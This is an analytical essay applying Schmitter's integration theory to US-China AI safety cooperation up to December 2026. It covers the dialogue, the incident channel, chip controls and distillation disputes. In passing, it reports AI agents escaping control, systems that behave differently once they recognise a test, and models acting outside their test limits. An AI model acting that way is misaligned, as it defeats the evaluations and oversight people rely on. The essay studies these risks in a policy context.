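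Nothing the United States and China have announced since 2024 limits the size, computing power or abilities of the AI that either may build, or requires either to delay a release. The Lima statement concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described concerns how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel is used after something has gone wrong. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also notes that the new dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

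In his commentary, Abiri regards the dialogue and the channel as a good first step. But because notification begins only after a problem has appeared, he thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Pre-release testing, which Bessent mentioned in his speech, comes closest to this. Even if the governments exchanged testing methods, each could still approve a model that had failed the tests.

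### Chip controls

The two governments have not agreed to limit the AI they build, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to restrict China's AI development. Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The US government therefore requires exporters to get a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, and it refuses licences for some of them.

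The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls. The Biden administration extended them in December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima summit, and restricted sales to 140 more companies and other organisations. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200.

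By the time of the Beijing summit, Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, on conditions that The Next Web called unusually elaborate. Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells in the United States. An American laboratory must check each shipment, the buyers must certify that they will not put the chips to military use, and the US government receives 25% of the revenue. China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford University.

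Washington tightened the controls again as the two governments were preparing to talk about AI in Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia to its export blacklist, one of them linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

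Bessent said after the May summit that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. If he is right, the licences granted before the summit have so far made less difference than their terms suggest.

Chinese commentators see a contradiction in this policy. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a week before the Shenzhen summit, welcomed dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. American officials reply that the two policies serve different purposes. Bessent said in one interview that the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

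### Accusations of theft

The other main dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid competitors from doing it with theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

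The US government made the charge itself on 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said that the Chinese government had probably known about them. China called the accusation groundless.

The accusation did not stop the talks in New York. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, suggested to Lim and Kok that later meetings might discuss distillation and AI weapons once the two sides trust each other more. He also said China regards a zero-sum attitude in Washington as the main problem, because the United States openly hopes to widen its lead.

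Some American supporters of a slowdown want to keep that lead too. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development for the sake of safety and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Beijing says that it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that would make it harder for China to catch up, and a slowdown that preserved the American lead would do that.

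Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide the future of their trade truce.

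## Which outcome AI safety cooperation most resembles

Schmitter built his theory for willing partners with a permanent institution and some shared objectives. The United States and China have no joint institution for AI safety, and they are competing over the technology itself. His categories may therefore not fit their cooperation at all.

### Whether the names apply

Schmitter excluded force in the sense of physical violence, but he included "bluff, bombast and brinkmanship". American chip controls are coercive in the everyday sense, since Washington uses them to hold back China's AI. But they involve no violence and don't enforce any joint decision by the two governments, so they don't rule the case out.

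The assumption of willing partners is harder to apply. Schmitter had in mind "consenting adult states" working on a common problem. Both governments take part in the AI talks voluntarily, but they have little in common beyond a few fears. Neither wants to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack, and neither wants criminals to use its models. Such fears are enough to start a narrow arrangement, but probably not enough to make the participants want more from one another, as the theory expects.

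Schmitter says his model predicts the first decision cycles poorly, and the dialogue that began in September 2026 has not completed one. He did expect that governments would rarely push for spillover in the early rounds, because insecurity and mistrust make negotiators cautious. That fits Washington and Beijing, but we would expect the same even without a theory of integration.

The names are still useful for describing cooperation, even before anyone can explain it. Rating scope and authority on separate scales shows how an official who presents a new dialogue as a breakthrough and a critic who calls it empty may both be right, the official about its scope and the critic about its authority. The scales also allow a comparison with older arrangements, such as the 1972 naval agreement. Schmitter thought encapsulated bodies were stable, but anyone who uses his word only as a description can't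 assume that the AI talks will last.

### Coding the record

The table covers everything the two governments have agreed to handle jointly on AI safety, starting from a baseline of no agreements before November 2023. Each sign shows the change from the previous step. Because no joint body exists, authority here means how far each commitment binds the two governments.

| Step | Scope | Authority | Reason |
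|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | + | 0 | First official talks on AI risk, with no promises |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | + | 0, arguably slightly + | Added nuclear decisions; a shared political promise that nobody can check |
| Lapse of the dialogue, 2025 | − | 0 | Talks stopped, but neither side withdrew the Lima statement |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | 0 | 0 | The leaders favoured new talks but published no date or agenda |
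| New York and Washington, September 2026 | + | 0 | A new dialogue and a planned incident channel, with no published duty to report |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | + on the American account only | 0 | Bessent described an understanding on military AI that China has not confirmed |

The Lima statement is the strongest candidate for an increase in authority. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. But it probably required little change from either country, so it stays within the zone of indifference.

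*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments in September 2026 as saying that the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which binds neither of them. The incident channel could raise authority if it came with a duty to warn the other side, but so far the governments have said only that they agreed to establish it.

The Shenzhen meeting produced even less that anyone can check. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, the agreement can't bind either leader to anything specific.

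### Encapsulation or spill-around

Cooperation counts as encapsulation only if the participants respond to a crisis with marginal changes and continue the original task. The talks are narrow and neither government seems in a hurry to expand them, but that alone does not make them a case of encapsulation.

Several shocks hit US-China relations in autumn 2026. The US government accused Chinese companies of distillation shortly before the New York session and tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned abruptly over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations. In 1999, a spy scandal was enough to close the exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

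These were weak tests, though, because none of them forced either government to decide what to do about the AI dialogue. They mainly show that the two leaders were willing to keep meeting, mostly about other things. The naval agreement had been running for more than seven years before the invasion of Afghanistan strained it, and by then both navies had officers who wanted to keep it. The AI incident channel has no publicly known staff or users. The earlier dialogue, begun in Geneva, did not survive its first serious test, a change of president in Washington. Encapsulation is a reasonable forecast for the new dialogue, but it has not happened yet.

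Spill-around requires only that cooperation extend to more subjects, without anyone gaining the power to make decisions about them. Since 2023 the two governments have taken up the general risks of AI, decisions to use nuclear weapons, and incidents that cross borders. If Bessent is right, they have added other military uses and may soon add the testing of models before release. They have given nobody the power to make decisions on these subjects. Some of the new subjects are also politically distant from the old ones, since trade officials who had been arguing about tariffs and rare earths now discuss AI agents that escape control.

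This growth may exist only on paper. Any meeting counts as a rise in scope when the starting point is zero, and the last two subjects depend on one American official's word. If the dialogue consists of one session and an unused telephone line, the change was too small to leave the zone of indifference. This is a serious objection, and it limits how confident anyone can be. AI also doesn't fit Schmitter's explanation that governments choose spill-around because it lets them add subjects few people argue about, but governments can expand their cooperation for other reasons.

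### Muddle-about and spill-back

Muddle-about would mean that the two governments discuss more while joint authority falls. This fits poorly, because neither government has disowned the promise that both recorded in the same terms in Lima. Their commitments may be getting vaguer as the agenda grows, since the accounts they have published in 2026 differ over what they discussed and even over the name of their dialogue, but a vague new commitment doesn't weaken an older one. The term fits better in its 2002 meaning of getting through a crisis without changing institutions, which could describe a good deal of American and Chinese diplomacy.

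The case for spill-back depends on what happened in 2025. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington, as did the State Department position whose acting holder had helped lead the American delegation. There was no agreement left that officials could simply resume. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. When talks resumed, economic officials ran them under the trade consultations.

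That was more than a suspension, because the participants did not return to the old terms. It was still not spill-back in the 1970 sense, because the Geneva talks had no authority to lose. The lapse belongs in the same unnamed cell as the renewed science agreement, where cooperation covers fewer subjects with about the same authority. Chip controls have made relations worse, but they do not change this coding. Tightening them withdrew nothing from the joint work, because Washington had never promised China access to its best chips under any AI safety arrangement.

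### A possible path to spillover

The incident channel contains the kind of technical link that Haas looked for, so spillover is less far-fetched than it sounds. An alert is useful only if both governments know which incidents to report. To agree on that, they may need a common measure of how dangerous a system is, which requires comparable tests. Once both sides run such tests, someone will ask why either government lets a company release a system that fails them. Each step would make the previous one work better, much as joint rules on rail freight helped the common market in steel.

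Kyle Chan described a similar start, though not the same outcome, at a Brookings event in October covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of trying to negotiate detailed disclosure rules at the outset. The two sides could then "build this as we go along".

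Hardly anyone with influence is pushing for the later steps. Haas's steel producers wanted common rules because they expected to profit from them, but American AI companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and there are no joint officials to broker a deal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. Governments can also stop at any point. They could agree on a list of reportable incidents and leave all testing to each side, just as the six founding members of the European Community turned down a transport community despite the strong technical case for it.

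### AI on the trade agenda

Schmitter expected officials to seal off a working arrangement from its surroundings. In September 2026 the two governments did nearly the opposite when they held the first session of the new dialogue inside their trade consultations. A week later they announced the incident channel with the other results of Xi's visit. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) lists some of those results: Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo.

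AI safety cooperation resembles the fragmented issue linkage that Haas described in the 1970s more than it resembles a sealed-off task. China seems to link the issues deliberately. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI exchanges were "integral to the vision" of a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces this attitude back to the Geneva talks. China apparently saw those talks as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship, somewhat like the earlier climate dialogues, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The climate comparison is not reassuring, because China suspended those dialogues in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan.

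But items on the same agenda are not necessarily part of the same bargain. Neither government has said that it gave up a tariff in return for a promise on AI, and officials may have just used a meeting that was already planned. In that case, they could hold the AI talks separately and lose little. But if concessions on one subject depend on concessions on the other, a dispute over soybeans could lead either government to close the incident channel.

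Chips are the most likely link between safety cooperation and trade, since they are traded goods and the main equipment for building the AI systems under discussion. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the issues the two governments still have to address. Beijing might offer more openness about incidents in exchange for better chips, and Washington would then have to decide whether that openness was worth a smaller lead in AI.

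The trade setting also has an advantage. Officials had already held the consultations seven times before using them for AI, so the AI dialogue immediately gained senior participants and a regular meeting, which the Geneva talks lacked. But the setting counts against classifying the dialogue as encapsulation, because officials have so far made little effort to protect it from the rest of the relationship. Spill-around does not require such protection.

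### A subject with no low politics

Neofunctionalists expected cooperation to begin in low politics and perhaps reach security much later. AI safety may offer no such starting point. The White House National Security Council helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, and the first firm understanding between the United States and China concerned nuclear weapons.

The choice of delegates for the Geneva meeting suggests that the two governments had rather different aims. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry led its side's delegation, though Geopolitechs notes that several Chinese technology and planning agencies also took part in a supporting role.

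Schmitter's condition was that governments must be able to separate out an area that they can manage jointly and compromise over. The 1972 naval agreement, which covered how ships behaved but not why they were there, suggests that a military subject can meet this condition. An equivalent for AI would cover what governments do when a system misbehaves and set aside which of them is building the better system.

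That separation is harder with AI because the same facts often bear on both questions. A full account of how an agent escaped could reveal to the other side how capable the agent was, what hardware it ran on and how the company guards its network. A report of a near-collision revealed much less to the other navy because its own crew had usually been there.

### What the two countries could wall off

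How much of AI safety can be separated from the race is partly a technical question. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas of research and policy. It assesses each for the risk that cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opening for sabotage.

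| Area | Example | Main dangers | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment and security; a partner builds in a hidden way to cheat | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side bends the standard to suit its own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build harmful systems | More challenging |
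| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Test methods reveal secrets or help to improve the model | More challenging |

Evaluation is the clearest example of how safety work can leak capability. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it. Researchers found that adding the instruction "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks, which helped testers, but developers have also since built it into some of their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

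Verification is safer in principle because it can confirm a claim one side has already made without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Most of the equivalent tools for AI are immature. Methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, to guard against hidden ways to cheat.

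By this measure, the incident channel is a sensible place to start. It falls under protocols, and the two sides could agree on what counts as an incident without revealing how their models work. They would also have to agree on which details to share, with whom, and how serious an incident must be to be reported, which they have not done publicly. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is riskier, though sharing general practices would reveal less than sharing the tests themselves.

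Neither government appears to have put verification on the agenda. Of the four areas, an agreement to limit AI development would need verification most, because neither side would accept a limit that the other could secretly ignore. Its absence suggests that the governments are not preparing for such an agreement, although they may also think it is too early to discuss verification.

These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the study did not set out to weigh the benefits of cooperation. All 22 contributors listed North American or European affiliations. A Chinese security official might rank the areas differently, since inspectors in data centres could seem especially dangerous to a country that wants to hide from its rival how many advanced chips it has.

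The study also found signs of the cross-border ties that neofunctionalists look for. Since 2017, China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Scientists with these ties could support wider cooperation, but they could also come under suspicion, as their predecessors in the weapons laboratories did.

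### What analysts expect from the talks

The 2024 talks had modest outcomes, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Sandia was one of the American laboratories that took part in the exchange of the 1990s. Before the talks resumed, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to define some basic terms at most, such as "frontier AI model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Expectations in China were similar. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work on risks the two countries clearly share.

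Some analysts would consider regular contact an achievement in itself. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings audience that he hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. He thought technical exchanges could make AI safer without binding limits, for instance if the two countries compared ways to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test.

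A habit of this kind would make limits easier to negotiate if both leaders came to want them, because officials would already share a vocabulary and know whom to call. But it would not make the leaders want limits. American and Soviet admirals, for example, met for years while their countries built more weapons.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who says that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI, and that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit it". Better information could encourage restraint if it showed that a rival was less advanced or less reckless than people feared, but it could also weaken restraint. China Daily reported an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models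 scored only about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year. An American official who confirmed that figure in talks would probably feel more pressure to hurry. If Chinese delegates believe that the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will say less about their accidents.

Dylan Welch is somewhat more hopeful in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Writing just before Xi's visit to Washington, he expected little from the talks but thought they could lay a foundation for more serious coordination as the dangers became harder to ignore. He pointed out that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had recently acted outside the limits of their tests, so both countries have the problem. Washington also has a nominally voluntary review of advanced models before release. On this view,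 restraint might follow further incidents, perhaps beginning with each country tightening its own rules and comparing them with the other's. The weakness of this view is that it relies on incidents that could also lead each government to blame the other.

The talks may also give both governments cover for racing, though a wish to hide the race seems a poor explanation for why they hold them. A dialogue lets them tell worried voters and allies that they are dealing with the danger while they continue to compete, which could reduce the pressure for limits. Bessent presents safety talks and an American lead as compatible aims, and Chu treats dialogue partly as a source of advantage. But the race is official policy in Washington, so the US government has little reason to hide it. Trump has rejected calls to slow down and wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Welch recounts.

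None of these expectations includes early limits on capability. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

### A classification and what would change it

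Spill-around best describes AI safety cooperation between the United States and China up to early December 2026, though the two halves of that judgement are not equally certain. Joint authority has very likely stayed about the same. No published commitment on AI has legal force, gives a third party a role or lets one government delay the other's systems, and both governments have had strong reasons to publicise a larger success.

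The rise in scope is less certain, with a probability of perhaps two in three. It depends on the dialogue meeting again and the incident channel coming into use. If neither happens, it would be more accurate to say that cooperation had barely begun. Encapsulation seems more likely than spillover over the next few years, but this forecast covers a first cycle, and Schmitter trusted his model least for first cycles.

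The following events would change the classification or make it firmer.

| Observable event | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The governments add further AI subjects, each with its own working group and no power to decide | Spill-around, with more confidence |
| The dialogue keeps meeting on the same subjects after a crisis over Taiwan or chips | Encapsulation |
| The governments publish a binding duty to report defined incidents within a set time | Build-up |
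| They add testing before release and agree to act on shared results | Spillover |
| They disown the Lima statement and close the dialogue | Spill-back |
| Neither government names staff for the channel or holds another session by the end of 2027 | A dormant arrangement |

If a joint rule made Washington or Beijing delay a model that it wanted to release, that would be the first clear sign that cooperation restrains capability. A delay that a government had already chosen for its own reasons would not count.

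If the first serious use of the incident channel brought a quick reply from the other capital, followed by a technical exchange that neither side turned into a public accusation, that would suggest officials had separated safety from the rivalry. No reply would suggest that the channel has the same weakness as the older military lines. The next change of president in Washington, due in January 2029, will test whether the new dialogue depends less on particular officials than the Geneva one did.

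The trade truce between the two countries, which now runs until 10 January 2027 according to Ng, may provide an earlier test. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, the talks are more independent of the trade bargain than they look.
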